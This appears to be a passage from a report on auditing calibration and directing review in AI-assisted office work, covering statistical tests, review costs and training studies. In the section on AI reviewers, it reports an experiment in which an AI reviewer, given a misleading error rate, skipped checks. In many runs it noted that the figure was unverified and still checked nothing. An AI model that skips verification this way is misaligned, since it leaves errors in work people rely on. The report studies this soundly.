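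St George's Hospital in London suspended heart transplants in 2000 because of concern that more patients were dying. Poloniecki, Sismanidis and colleagues (2004), in *Retrospective cohort study of false alarm rates*, applied seven statistical methods to all 371 transplants in the programme. An ordinary test with a 5% false-alarm rate, repeated after every operation, would have had a 17% chance of raising at least one false alarm, while a sequential test kept that chance at 5%.

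At the end of the series, three methods indicated a death rate above the benchmark and four didn't. Poloniecki and colleagues point out that nobody can calculate a false-alarm rate if they choose the test after seeing bad results. So if the firm noticed Tomas because of three errors in 20, it should start his score at zero and use new outputs.

Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel (2021), in *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration*, make the same criticism of standard calibration tests, which are valid only if the evaluation period is fixed in advance. They propose e-values, a measure of evidence that remains valid whenever the analyst stops. The ratio behind Wald's score is one example. At a score of 2.89, the results are 18 times as likely at an error rate of 15% as at 5%. A firm that wants to monitor a worker indefinitely can drop the lower limit and act when the ratio reaches 20. The chance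 of ever flagging a calibrated worker is then at most 5%.

This guarantee can fail when verdicts arrive late. *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts* (2026) explains that multiplying the evidence doesn't work for forecasts that look several periods ahead, because new forecasts go out before the old ones resolve. Similarly, if Tomas takes revenue from the wrong column in three briefs before anyone tells him about the first, his score rises by 3.3 and a single mistake puts him over the limit. The firm should count errors from the same source once, or space out the outputs it checks.

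And the 5% applies to each worker. If the firm runs the test on 100 calibrated people, it will still flag about five.

### Is it the person or the system?

A real gap could come from the people, their tasks, the AI or the reviewers. A control chart helps narrow down the cause. *Shewharts Forgotten Lessons* (2018), an article applying the statistician Walter Shewhart's ideas to medical performance, distinguishes two kinds of variation. Common-cause variation comes from the way the whole system works, while special-cause variation needs its own explanation. The two require different kinds of action.

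Shewhart's usual limits are three standard deviations either side of the average. If a team gets 15% of the work it marks as 95% confident wrong, a worker with 20 such items checked would have three errors on average, and anything up to seven is within the limits. If every worker is within the limits, the firm should look for a cause that affects the whole team. If one person has nine errors, it should look at that person's work first.

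What follows is mostly reasoning about the traces that each cause ought to leave. Nobody seems to have tested these comparisons on office work.

An auditor can check whether AI affects the gap by having people do some of the same kind of work without it. In the second experiment by Fernandes and colleagues, the gap was almost the same with ChatGPT as without it. A firm with similar results shouldn't expect a better AI tool to fix its workers' calibration.

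### Harder tasks

People tend to be most overconfident on hard tasks, and on easy ones they are often less overconfident or even underconfident. Psychologists call this the hard–easy effect, and it arises because people's confidence usually changes less than their accuracy. The medical students who diagnosed rheumatology cases fit this pattern. The less accurate group was overconfident and the more accurate group was slightly underconfident, but the more accurate group also had ChatGPT.

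The gap between stated confidence and accuracy can grow because more of the work is difficult, even if no one has become a worse judge of their own work. Suppose people at a firm state 95% confidence in both routine and difficult briefs, but are right on 93% of the routine ones and 77% of the difficult ones. If a quarter of the briefs are difficult, overall accuracy is 89% and the gap is 6 points. If half are difficult, accuracy falls to 85% and the gap grows to 10 points.

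If accuracy stays the same within each type of task while the mix of tasks changes, this suggests that the new mix caused the gap. Hospitals have the same problem when they start to admit sicker patients. *Modeling the patient mix for risk-adjusted CUSUM charts* examines how such a shift can change a monitoring chart's false alarm rate, even if the chart already adjusts for risk.

Poloniecki and colleagues show how to test this explanation. For 132 of the transplants, they had data on risk factors such as the ages of the patient and the donor. From those factors, they would have expected about 9% of the patients to die within 30 days, but 18% did, so the known risk factors couldn't account for all the deaths. A firm can similarly compare this year's accuracy with what it would have been if each type of task had last year's accuracy and this year's share of the work.

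Auditors have to decide which tasks are hard before they see the verdicts. If they call tasks hard because people got them wrong, the "hard" group will include all the tasks that people got wrong by chance, and even perfectly calibrated workers will look overconfident on it.

### A new AI model

When a firm's AI tool switches to a new model, any effect should begin on a known date and appear among everyone who uses the tool. Suppose 92 of 100 checked outputs were right before an update and 80 of 100 afterwards. The 12-point drop is about 2.5 times its standard error, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

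The date has to come from the update log, because anyone who finds the largest drop in two years of results and then looks for an event near it will nearly always find one. Hospitals face the same question when a surgical team changes, and *Statistical process monitoring to improve quality assurance of inpatient care* recommends a running total (a cumulative sum, or CUSUM) to decide whether quality has declined since.

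A staggered rollout gives better evidence. If accuracy falls by 12 points in the teams with the new model and by 3 points in the teams still using the old one, the update probably accounts for about 9 of the 12 points. The firm can also run both models on the same 50 past tasks and have reviewers check the unedited drafts.

An update to the AI can change workers' confidence as well as their accuracy, because people tend to adopt the level of certainty expressed in the AI's answers. If the new model's answers sound more certain than the old one's, workers' average confidence may rise on the date of the update even if their work is no better. The firm should plot confidence and accuracy separately, because a chart of the gap alone can't show which one changed.

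### Skipped checking

If a firm keeps the AI's drafts, it can compare them with what workers hand over. Here are two invented workers who both mark their work 95%:

| | Draft accuracy | Final accuracy | Share of faulty drafts corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lena | 85% | 85% | None |
| Omar | 70% | 85% | Half |

(The last column assumes that neither worker adds new errors.)

Lena and Omar both have a gap of 10 points. Lena's checking adds nothing, if she checks at all. Omar catches half of his faulty drafts, but his drafts are twice as likely as Lena's to be faulty, perhaps because his tasks are harder for the AI. Telling Omar to check more carefully would be unfair and probably wouldn't help much.

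Lena might have left her draft unedited because she didn't check it, or because she read it thoroughly and missed the errors. Seeding a draft with known errors can help distinguish the two. If she misses a wrong date that anyone who opened the source would notice, she probably didn't open it. If she catches wrong dates but misses omissions, she is checking but lacks a way to notice what's missing.

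### Personal use of the scale

Some people write 95% where others, equally sure, would write 85%. Fox, McDonogh and colleagues (2024), in *Reliable, rapid, and remote measurement of metacognitive bias*, measured this habit with a phone game in which players judged which of two icons contained more dots and then rated their confidence. Forty judgments were enough to measure a player's average confidence reliably. When people played again, usually within days, their averages were very similar (test–retest reliability 0.86). The habit also carried over to a slower laboratory version of the task (correlation 0.64).

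The game adjusted its difficulty to keep everyone's accuracy about the same, so differences in confidence could show up clearly. *Skill and self-knowledge* likewise suggests studying how people use the confidence scale by averaging each person's confidence across all answers, right and wrong. An office can get closer to these conditions by giving several workers the same ten or twenty tasks. If two people do equally well but one reports 95% confidence and the other 80%, and this pattern repeats every month, the difference probably comes from how they use the scale.

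Such habits can have personal causes. Fox and colleagues found lower confidence among people with more symptoms of anxiety and depression. A firm shouldn't try to diagnose anyone from their confidence reports, and it doesn't need to. If a person's reports are still higher for good work than for bad, the firm can adjust them, for example by reading 95% as 85%.

### Stricter reviewers

Stricter review can also create a gap, even when the workers, the tasks and the AI stay the same. Suppose reviewers pass 98% of correct outputs and 30% of wrong ones. If perfectly calibrated workers report 95% confidence, about 95% of their outputs will pass, so no gap appears. Now suppose a new head of review makes the reviewers more cautious, and they pass only 90% of correct outputs but still 30% of wrong ones. The pass rate falls to 87%, and the same workers look overconfident by 8 points.

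If new reviewers or new instructions caused the change in results, it should appear at every confidence level and among all workers, starting when they were introduced. A new AI model can produce the same pattern. To distinguish the two, the firm can return some outputs from before the change to the reviewers' queue without marking them as old. If reviewers now fail work that passed before, the standard has changed. It makes sense to do this check first, because it takes little effort and a change in reviewers distorts all the other comparisons.

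### Matching the response to the findings

Several causes can operate at once. For example, a new model might produce better drafts, so people check them less. The table is therefore a starting point, and more than one row may apply to a firm.

| Pattern of findings | Likely explanation | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The interval includes the stated confidence but is wide | Too few checks to tell | No action yet; keep checking |
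| The whole interval is within the firm's tolerance | Good calibration | No action |
| Reviewers now fail old outputs that they once passed | Stricter reviewers | No action on workers; agree on a standard and rescore |
| The gap began with an update, and unedited drafts got worse | A changed AI model | Change the tool or go back to the old model; review more until then |
| Accuracy is steady within each type of task, but hard tasks are more common | Harder tasks | Change who or what does the hard tasks, or review those tasks |
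| Errors in the drafts survive into the finished work | Skipped or ineffective checking | Training in how to check, with time to do it; review meanwhile |
| The whole team is overconfident, with AI and without it | A shared habit of overconfidence | Training for the team |
| One worker crosses the sequential test's upper limit and does worse than colleagues on the same tasks | An individual problem | Training for that worker; review of their confident work meanwhile |
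| One worker's numbers are always high, but lower ones still point to the errors | Personal use of the scale | No change to the work; adjust how the firm reads the numbers |
| There is no gap, but errors are as common in confident work as in doubtful work | Poor discrimination | Review by stakes or at random, since confidence can't guide it |

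## When to require stricter review

Several of these findings are reasons to require stricter review, which is expensive. If a second person spent 15 minutes on each of the invented firm's 10,000 monthly outputs, the reviews would take 2,500 hours a month, the work of about 16 full-time employees. Whether that is worth paying for depends on how many errors the reviews would catch and how much those errors would have cost.

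### The break-even error rate

Reviewing a stratum pays when

error rate × share of errors the review catches × cost of an error > cost of the review

Someone has to fix an error whether it is found early or late, so the calculation counts only the extra time people spend when it is found late. Suppose a 15-minute review catches 70% of errors, and each error that gets through takes an extra 300 minutes. The break-even error rate is then 15/(0.7 × 300), or about 7.1%.

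A firm that took reports of 95% at face value would exempt that work from review, but its audited error rate is above break-even:

| Reported confidence | Claimed error rate | Audited error rate | Hours to review all outputs | Hours the review saves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5% | 15% | 1,500 | 3,150 |
| 80% | 20% | 20% | 625 | 1,750 |
| 60% | 40% | 40% | 375 | 2,100 |

Reviewing the 6,000 outputs at the top confidence level would catch 630 of their 900 errors. The firm would lose a net 1,650 hours a month by exempting them from review. Firms should therefore use audited error rates, not stated confidence, to decide what to review. Confidence reports can sort outputs into groups, but only an audit can measure each group's error rate.

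The firm can decide without precise figures. The sample of 120 outputs put accuracy at the top confidence level between 77% and 91%, so the error rate is probably at least 9%, which is above the break-even rate. The time lost to an error is harder to estimate, but the firm can calculate the minimum loss that would justify review. At an error rate of 15%, review saves time overall if an error wastes more than 143 minutes. Managers who can't agree on whether an error wastes 300 minutes or 600 may still agree that it wastes more than 143.

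Lijo recommends reporting this kind of threshold and calculates one from an experiment with consultants. On a task that researchers chose because GPT-4 handled it badly, consultants who had GPT-4 and an overview of prompting took 26.2 minutes on average, compared with 37.7 for those without GPT-4. But they were right only 60% of the time, compared with 84.5% for those without it. Using GPT-4 therefore saved time overall only if someone could catch and undo a wrong answer in less than about 47 minutes.

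If a firm can't tell the outputs in a stratum apart, they are all equally worth reviewing, so reviewing only half of them makes little sense. The statistician W. Edwards Deming had a similar rule for parts arriving at a factory. SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* explains that, under certain conditions, inspecting either all of the parts or none of them costs least.

### How long to check

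The break-even rule treats a review as a fixed 15 minutes. In Lijo's model, the person checking an AI's draft chooses how long to look. The model assumes that:

- a draft contains at most one error that matters
- if there is an error, the time needed to find it follows an exponential distribution with mean κ, so the chance of finding it within *V* minutes is 1 − e^(−*V*/κ)
- repairs always work
- the checker minimises total expected time, including the later cost of missed errors, based on a belief about how often drafts are wrong
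- the checker decides how long to look in advance and doesn't stop early

Let *q* be the share of drafts with an error, *c* the cost of a missed error and *R* the cost of repairing one found in time. If the checker's belief about *q* is correct, the best checking time is

*V* = κ ln(*q*/*q*†), where *q*† = κ/(*c* − *R*)

and zero if *q* is below *q*†. With the costs from Lijo's earlier example (κ = 5, *R* = 10 and *c* = 600 minutes), *q*† is the familiar 0.85%:

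| Drafts with an error | Best checking time | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 17.8 minutes | 0.85% of drafts |
| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 0.85% |
| 1% | 0.8 minutes | 0.85% |
| 0.5% | None | 0.5% |

As the AI improves, people check less, so the rate of missed errors stays the same until checking is no longer worth the time. If an error remains, another minute of checking has about a one in five chance of finding it, and finding it saves 590 minutes. The extra minute is therefore worthwhile as long as the chance of a remaining error is above 0.85%. With a worse AI, the checker takes longer to reach that threshold but still stops there. A firm that buys a better AI may therefore get faster work with just as many errors. To reduce the errors, it could make checking quicker, for example by having the AI link each figure to its source.

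In the model, trusting the AI too much can also look efficient. Suppose 30% of drafts are wrong but the checker believes 3% are. She checks each draft for 6.3 minutes instead of 17.8 and finds fewer errors to fix, which saves about 12 minutes a draft. But errors now get through in 8.5% of drafts instead of 0.85%, which adds 46 minutes a draft later on. The net loss is about 34 minutes a draft, but a manager who looks only at timesheets will see the 12 minutes saved. In general, if the checker underestimates the error rate by a factor of *m* but still checks a little, the loss is κ(*m* − 1 − ln *m*). It is better to trust the AI too little than too much, since overestimating the error rate tenfold would lose her only 7 minutes a draft.

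The same formula can be used to estimate how much time the invented firm could lose because of the confidence gap. A review that catches 70% of errors in 15 minutes has a κ of about 12.5 minutes. At an error rate of 15%, the best review would take 16 minutes, close to the fixed 15. A reviewer who believed the workers' claimed error rate of 5% would spend only about 2 minutes and catch 17% of errors. Across the 6,000 outputs at the top level, the firm would lose about 1,100 hours a month.

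These figures depend on the assumptions. If checkers stop at the first error they find, slightly more errors get through with a better AI (0.84% of drafts when 2% are wrong, compared with 0.60% when 30% are wrong). The conclusion about trust depends less on the assumptions. No matter how the chance of finding an error grows with checking time, people who underestimate the error rate check no longer than they should and miss at least as many errors as they would with an accurate estimate.

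### The test on AI reviewers

In the experiment with figures from company filings, Lijo tested parts of the model on AI reviewers. The reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, could look up nine lines of the companies' accounts, one at a time. Its instructions counted each lookup as 3 minutes spent and a missed error as 10 hours lost. With those values, checking all nine lines saves time on average if more than 4.5% of drafts are wrong.

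When the instructions gave the true error rate, the reviewer checked more as the rate rose, as the model predicts, but the increase was abrupt. In 96% of reviews it looked up either none or all nine of the lines, and it switched from none to all nine at error rates of 2% to 5%. Partial checks would still have been useful, since one lookup caught 32% of the planted errors and three caught 48%.

When the instructions said that 3% of drafts were wrong but 30% actually were, the AI reviewer looked up nothing in 29 of 40 reviews. At the stated rates, skipping lookups saved 21 minutes a draft but lost 135 minutes. A warning to treat the 3% as unverified made little difference. In 26 of 40 reviews, the AI reviewer noted that the figure was unverified and still checked nothing.

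The experiment didn't really test the prediction that better AI leaves the rate of missed errors unchanged, because a full check caught every planted error. It also used one AI model that was told its costs explicitly, so it is weak evidence about people. Still, many firms now use one AI to review another's work, and this result suggests they should be careful about what they tell the reviewer.

### Other ways to direct review

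In the invented firm, the error rates at all three confidence levels are above the break-even rate, so with enough reviewers it should review everything. If it has only 1,000 hours a month for review, it can check just the outputs marked 60% and 80%, which saves 3,850 hours. Spending the same time on 4,000 outputs chosen at random would save 2,800. Even badly calibrated confidence reports can therefore help the firm decide what to review first.

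Task type and stakes have an advantage over stated confidence because the firm knows both before the work starts and workers can't change them to avoid a review. The rule measures stakes by the time an error wastes. If a mistake in a certain kind of brief wastes more than 18 hours, a 15-minute review saves time on average even at an error rate of 2%.

In *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*, Chohlas-Wood (2026) simulated several ways to direct review in SNAP, the US programme that helps low-income households buy food. In one, a statistical model ranks cases by risk, using facts such as household size and income. In another, an AI flags specific discrepancies, such as wages that don't match a pay stub. A third combines the two, so that reviewers check the flags in the riskiest cases first and later search the cases without flags.

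Of 27 jurisdictions with error rates high enough to incur a penalty, the combined method brought 26 below the threshold, compared with 25 for risk scores and 19 for flags. Where both the combined method and risk scores alone succeeded, risk scores typically cost about seven times as much. Flags were cheap because reviewers knew where to look, but flags couldn't reveal income an applicant had never mentioned.

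Much of the saving comes from the study's assumptions that checking a flag takes 5 minutes and leads to the correction of 80% of real errors, while an unguided check of one part of a case takes 10 minutes and succeeds half the time. The flags were also simulated, so the study doesn't show how well a real AI would do. But the principle carries over to an office, where an analyst who names a claim she couldn't verify is giving the reviewer a flag.

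The AI's own confidence is easy to collect but can change with the software's settings. Yorke tested a rule that sends an output to a person whenever the AI's score is below 0.99. The rule flagged between 0.9% and 41.0% of outputs across eight versions of the AI set-up, although their accuracy was almost the same. With the main version, it flagged 36% of outputs, and the rest were 83.6% accurate, compared with 69.6% for all outputs. With a version that reasoned step by step before answering, it flagged 0.9% and had almost no effect. Part of the problem may be that Yorke's procedure sometimes read the score before the AI had reached its final answer. A firm that uses such scores should audit the outputs above the threshold, and do so again after any change in settings.

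Even a perfectly calibrated AI score may not help people much. In *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2025), 703 people guessed the colour of a card from a partly hidden pile, then revised the guess after seeing an AI's probability. The researchers kept the AI calibrated but varied which cards people saw. In some groups, red was reliably more likely when both the person and the AI were more confident in red; in another group, this was less often true. Among people whose first guess was wrong, those in the groups where this pattern was more reliable ended up with the best guess at least 15 percentage points more often. A firm should therefore check accuracy for each combination of worker confidence and AI score before using the two together.

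Logs of what a worker opened or looked up may be more informative than either. In Lijo's trials with misleading or accurate error rates, the AI corrected the figure in all 20 reviews in which it looked up a line that exposed the error. All 16 missed errors came from reviews in which it never looked. People are harder to monitor, because an analyst can open the accounts without reading them. If she knows that the log is used to decide who gets reviewed, she may open every file. Logs about individuals raise the same data protection issues as confidence reports.

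Random selection is a poor way to find errors, but the firm needs to select some work at random from every stratum, including any it exempts. Otherwise it won't notice when exempt work gets worse.

### When to stop using confidence reports

Sometimes confidence seems informative only because it follows task type. Here is an invented team with 2,000 briefs:

| | Marked 95% | Marked 60% | Error rate at either level |
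|---|---|---|---|
| Routine briefs | 900 | 100 | 5% |
| Complex briefs | 300 | 700 | 30% |
| Error rate for all briefs | 11% | 27% | |

A complex brief is equally likely to be wrong whether its author marks it 95% or 60%. The bottom row makes the team seem to know where its errors are only because the workers know that complex briefs are harder, which the firm already knew. The firm should review the complex briefs and ignore the confidence reports.

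A firm should also stop using confidence to direct review if every confidence level is on the same side of the break-even rate and reviewers have enough time, because the confidence reports then can't change any decision. Collecting the reports for one month a year would show whether they have become useful again. The question about unverified claims can stay on the form, since reviewers can still use the answers to decide where to look.

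A few dozen checks aren't enough to conclude that workers' stated confidence is unrelated to their error rates. With 30 checks at each confidence level, true error rates of 15% and 30% could easily look the same.

### How review fails

At an error rate of 15%, a 15-minute review has to catch at least a third of errors to be worthwhile. A reviewer may catch fewer if she asks the same AI whether the brief is correct, since the AI is likely to repeat its own mistake. She should check the brief against its sources before she sees any AI assessment of it.

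Reviewers can also run out of time. If the number of outputs grows by half and the number of reviewers stays the same, each 15-minute review shrinks to 10 minutes. In Lijo's model, the share of errors caught then falls from 70% to 55%, though the firm's records still list every output as reviewed. Long queues also delay work. Chohlas-Wood notes that extra review could delay benefits for people entitled to them, and a late brief can be useless.

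Review may also make people less careful, because each person can leave the checking to someone else. Suppose analysts' error rate rises from 15% to 33% when they know a second person will check their work. The review still catches 70% of the errors, but the firm is no better off than without review, apart from any time the analysts save. The firm should therefore keep auditing the version that workers hand over, before the reviewer changes it.

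There's some experimental evidence that the way a firm divides responsibility matters. Liu and Wu (2026), in *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, randomly assigned 96 doctors in China to four groups. Each doctor diagnosed ten written cases, saw advice from GPT-5.2 and could then change the diagnosis. The groups differed in what the doctors read about who was responsible:

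| Responsibility | Final accuracy | Gap between confidence and accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No statement | 59% | 15 points |
| Doctor fully responsible | 60% | 19 points |
| Shared equally with the AI's developers | 50% | 38 points |
| Reminder of responsibility when doctor and AI disagreed | 72% | 4 points |

(The gap ignores direction, so it doesn't show whether doctors were overconfident or underconfident.)

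Telling doctors that they were fully responsible made no clear difference. Equal responsibility made their calibration much worse. Their accuracy was also lower, though that could be due to chance. Reminders at the moment of disagreement improved both calibration and accuracy. The size of these effects is uncertain because the study had only 24 doctors in each group and no real patients. Liu and Wu also didn't measure whether doctors felt less responsible, and they note that people may start to ignore reminders they see every day.

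The experiment divided responsibility between a doctor and an AI's developers, not between a worker and a second reviewer, so applying its findings to office review takes some guesswork. It seems sensible to name one person responsible for each output and to give the reviewer a specific task, such as checking three figures against the accounts. A reminder should also appear when the worker and the AI disagree, though it won't help when both make the same mistake.

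### Tightening and relaxing review

Manufacturers have long had rules for when to inspect more or less. The third edition of ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2026) covers series of batches from a single producer and process. The standard also applies outside factories. The second edition, ISO (1999), listed records and administrative procedures among its uses, and Vandenbemden writes in *Third Revision of ISO 2859-1* that "supplier" in the revised rules includes internal suppliers.

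Codex Alimentarius' *Proposed Draft General Guidelines on Sampling*, written for the international food trade, sets out the rules from an earlier edition. A firm could adapt them by treating a month's outputs from one team, at one confidence level and with one AI model, as a batch:

| Change | Rule for batches of goods | Version for a confidence audit |
|---|---|---|
| Tighten | Two of five consecutive batches fail | One month fails: start reviewing that stratum |
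| Return to normal | Five consecutive batches pass | Five consecutive months pass: stop reviewing it |
| Reduce sampling | Ten consecutive batches pass with few faults, and production is steady | Ten months pass with the same AI model and kind of work: audit fewer outputs |
| End the reduction | One batch fails, or production becomes irregular | One month fails, or the AI model changes |
| Stop | Five batches fail under tightened inspection | Five months fail under review: stop using AI for that task until someone fixes the cause |

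Suppose a team fails a month's audit if the auditors find 11 or more errors in 120 outputs that workers rated at 95% confidence. A team with a true error rate of 5% on these outputs would fail about 4% of the time, and a team with a rate of 15% would fail about 98% of the time.

The version for audits requires stricter review after one failure because a failed batch of goods can stay in the warehouse, while a month's briefs have already gone out. Waiting also wastes more time than reviewing unnecessarily. Reviewing a team's 6,000 outputs when only 5% are wrong wastes 450 hours a month, but failing to review them when 15% are wrong wastes 1,650.

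The firm has to judge each month's work as it was before review. A review that catches 70% of errors turns a 15% error rate into 4.5%. If auditors sampled the reviewed versions, the team would appear to have improved, the firm would stop the review, and the errors would return.

Under reduced inspection, samples are typically two-fifths of the normal size, so the firm would check 48 outputs instead of 120. The 2026 edition also lets inspectors skip randomly chosen batches from producers with a consistently good record. Few firms are likely to qualify for this with AI-assisted work, because a new AI model ends the steady conditions that the rules require.

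### One severe confident error

Monthly rules are too slow for some errors. Suppose an analyst marks a brief 95% confident, but the brief omits that the supplier is insolvent. This counts as only one error in measuring her calibration, but it shows how much harm an error in this kind of brief can do. If acting on it would waste 300 hours, the break-even error rate for a 15-minute review falls to about 0.12%. The firm would need about 2,500 checks without an error to show that the true rate is that low, so it can't wait for the audit to settle whether these briefs need review.

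If work marked with the top confidence level contains even one severe error, the firm should act the same day. It should hold similar briefs that haven't gone out, recheck recent ones that used the same source, template or AI model, and review all new briefs of that kind. It should also find out why the analyst missed the error. If the AI left out an insolvency because its database was a year old, every analyst who used that database may have made the same mistake.

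Codex Alimentarius likewise recommends judging serious and lesser faults separately. In its example, the acceptable rate is 0.65% for serious faults and 6.5% for others, and a batch must pass both tests. An office could count severe errors separately so that a low overall error rate doesn't hide them.

The review can end once someone has fixed the cause and confirmed that the fix works, for example by rerunning the old cases. If nobody finds a cause, the review should continue as long as an error of that kind could waste 300 hours. The firm can examine the analyst's own record separately, with the sequential test.

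## When to train workers, and what training achieves

Review catches errors that workers have already made. Training might prevent some of those errors, or help workers tell which of their outputs are doubtful. The right kind depends on what the audit found:

| Finding | Training | What should improve |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence is too high, but lower for wrong outputs (Karl) | Feedback on the worker's own calibration record | Calibration |
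| Errors are as common in confident work as in doubtful work (Ines) | Practice in checking and in recognising where the AI fails | Discrimination, and perhaps accuracy |
| Confidence is too low | Evidence of the worker's good results | Calibration |

Calibration feedback is the cheapest of these, but it improves the work least. If the invented firm's workers learned to state 85% confidence in work they now mark as 95%, that work would contain just as many errors as before. Feedback is more useful if workers use their confidence to decide how long to check or when to ask a colleague, as they presumably often do.

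### Feedback on confidence compared with lessons on the subject

Stone and Opel (2000), in *Training to Improve Calibration and Discrimination*, compared two of these approaches. They showed 84 students with little knowledge of art history 100 slides of artworks. For each slide, students gave the probability that the work came from the later of two periods. The students then split into three groups for 45 minutes:

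- One group received performance feedback. An experimenter spent two to five minutes with each student, explaining a graph of their calibration and advising them to avoid extreme answers where appropriate.
- Another received environmental feedback, which means information about the subject. Here it was a 30-minute lecture on how to recognise each period.
- The third did an unrelated task.

Everyone then judged 100 new slides. On the harder half, the results before and after were:

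| Group | Overconfidence (points) | Accuracy | Discrimination (Murphy's resolution) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance feedback | 19 → 11 | 56% → 58% | 0.048 → 0.039 |
| Lecture | 18 → 18 | 57% → 71% | 0.054 → 0.092 |
| No training | 19 → 17 | 58% → 60% | 0.055 → 0.056 |

Performance feedback reduced students' overconfidence but did not make them better at telling the periods apart. The lecture improved that skill but did not reduce overconfidence. The students who got feedback improved mainly because they rarely answered 0% or 100% any more. Their advantage over the untrained group was borderline statistically significant on the harder slides and not significant on the easier ones.

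On the easier slides, the lecture raised accuracy by 7 points but confidence by more, so overconfidence grew from 4 to 11 points. Stone and Opel suggest that the lecture made the features of each period sound like firm rules, so students thought they had learned more than they had. A firm that teaches analysts five signs of a bad AI draft could have the same problem. It should follow the lesson with feedback on how many errors the analysts still miss.

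*The Impact of Feedback on Perceptual Decision-Making and Metacognition* (Haddara and Rahnev, 2022) reports two experiments with 518 people, about half of whom were told after every visual judgment whether they had been right. The feedback improved their calibration, but even after seven days of training it had no effect on how well they did the task or how well their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. Office workers may be able to learn more from each mistake. If a reviewer tells an analyst that her revenue figure came from the wrong year, she can check the year next time, but if she hears only that the brief failed, she can do little except feel less sure of the next one.

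### How much training people need

*Training for calibration* (Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1980) is the classic study. In its first experiment, people attended 11 sessions. In each session they answered 200 general-knowledge questions, then spent 5 to 10 minutes discussing their calibration graph and scores with an experimenter. Their calibration improved considerably, but almost all of the improvement came after the first round of feedback. A second experiment with three sessions showed the same pattern. The training also modestly improved calibration on several related tasks, but not on two others.

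Benson and Önkal (1992), in *The effects of feedback and training on the performance of probability forecasters*, also found that improvement came in a single step. People made 55 forecasts in each of four sessions, and those who received calibration feedback improved between the second and third.

One good session may therefore be enough, but it requires many judgments, and the invented firm checks only about two outputs per worker each month. The firm could build a practice set from old AI drafts that reviewers have already checked. A worker who spends 90 seconds on each of 100 short claims would finish in two and a half hours and have a calibration record. Since training transfers poorly to other kinds of work, the claims should come from the work the worker usually does. The firm would still have to find out whether workers' confidence in whole briefs becomes more accurate.

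Shorter training can help somewhat. In *Calibration training for improving probabilistic judgments using an interactive app* (Gruetzemacher, Lee and Paradice, 2023), 153 business students made 52 college football forecasts over 11 weeks. The more challenging version of the app's training took less than 30 minutes and modestly reduced overconfidence.

### When a course makes underconfidence worse

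Kelly and Mandel (2024) tested a three-to-four-hour commercial online course in *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments*. Before and after the course, 70 Canadian intelligence analysts answered questions about the populations of large cities. They judged 20 statements true or false and stated their confidence, then gave 20 ranges that they were 90% sure contained the right figure.

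Before the course, the analysts were overconfident about the ranges and underconfident about the statements. The course greatly improved their ranges but made them more underconfident about the statements. Average overconfidence over both tasks fell from 21 points to 1, partly because of this greater underconfidence. Analysts who improved more on one task didn't tend to improve more on the other, although both were about city populations.

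Kelly and Mandel conclude that the course lowered analysts' confidence in general instead of teaching them to judge when they were right. The course materials focused on overconfidence, and trainees were told that they would probably be overconfident at first. The study had no untrained group. Most analysts took the second test within a few days, so the study doesn't show how long the effects last.

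A firm shouldn't send every worker on a course like this. Mandel and Barnes scored forecasts by Canadian analysts who were underconfident in their real work, and the course might have made such forecasts worse. An underconfident worker needs feedback such as "you gave 60 outputs a confidence of 60%, and 50 of them were right." That advice is a reasonable guess, since none of these studies tested it on underconfident people.

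The course does include one technique, the equivalent bet test, that can correct confidence in either direction. Suppose an analyst records 60% confidence that a brief is right. She imagines choosing between two bets that each pay $1,000, one on the brief being right and the other on a wheel with a 60% chance of winning. If she prefers the bet on the brief, 60% is too low, and if she prefers the wheel, it's too high. She adjusts her figure until she has no preference.

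### Right-or-wrong feedback, scores and money

Telling workers which outputs failed, or giving them a score, may not be enough to improve their calibration. Martin and Mandel (2025), in *Calibration Feedback With the Practical Scoring Rule Does Not Improve Calibration*, tested both kinds of feedback in experiments with 610 and 871 people. Participants chose the larger of two urban areas and stated their confidence. One group learned after each answer whether it was right. Another also received a score designed to be easy to understand and, after each block of questions, a summary of how over- or underconfident they had been. Neither group's calibration improved. Benson and Önkal likewise found that right-or-wrong feedback had very little effect.

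Haddara and Rahnev did find better calibration with that kind of feedback, so the evidence conflicts. A plausible explanation from Stone and Opel is that such feedback helps when it shows people they are doing worse than they thought. In one experiment they describe, feedback on five deceptively hard practice questions removed people's overconfidence, while in another, feedback on a vocabulary test increased it.

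By this reasoning, right-or-wrong feedback wouldn't help much in the invented firm. A worker who marks 20 outputs as 95% certain will hear "right" about 17 times and may think things are going well. Few people would notice that they had three errors when 95% confidence implies one. A summary of results at each confidence level shows the difference, though the summaries in Martin and Mandel's experiments weren't enough. In the experiments by Lichtenstein and Fischhoff and by Stone and Opel, someone discussed the results with each person, which may have helped.

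Shaw and Nave had more success with money and immediate feedback. In their third puzzle experiment, some participants earned money for correct answers and learned at once whether each answer was right. According to Shimabukuro, they overrode 42.3% of the AI's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% without the incentives. Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026) also credits the combination of incentives and feedback. Even so, these participants accepted more than half of the wrong answers, and wrong advice still reduced their accuracy.

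These results are compatible because Martin and Mandel measured whether confidence matched accuracy, while Shaw and Nave measured whether people rejected bad advice. People can solve a puzzle with extra effort, but they can't work out the population of a city they know nothing about. Shaw and Nave's participants also learned from the feedback that their assistant was unreliable. Since they received money and feedback together, the experiment can't show which mattered more.

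Paying people for correct answers can change their behaviour without making them more willing to admit doubt. In the film-detail experiments, Marcoccia and colleagues found that these payments led people to request AI advice less often and answer more accurately, but they still said "I don't know" much less often than people without AI.

A firm might therefore get more careful checking by rewarding correct work and giving prompt feedback, but it shouldn't expect better confidence reports as a result. Prompt feedback is hard to give on real briefs because reviewers may need weeks to reach a verdict. Practice drafts avoid this delay and allow rewards that would make no sense in ordinary work. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), an experiment on how much people hand over to AI assistants, some participants earned 10 points for a correct answer they reached alone or with guidance from the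 AI, 5 if they asked it for a partial result, and 1 if they asked for the answer itself.

### Learning from a cautious AI

The November 2026 experiment with white blood cell images was designed to teach 300 novices calibration by example. Participants judged 100 images and saw the right answer after each. They then judged 100 more and saw the AI's prediction after each, and finally judged 180 without help.

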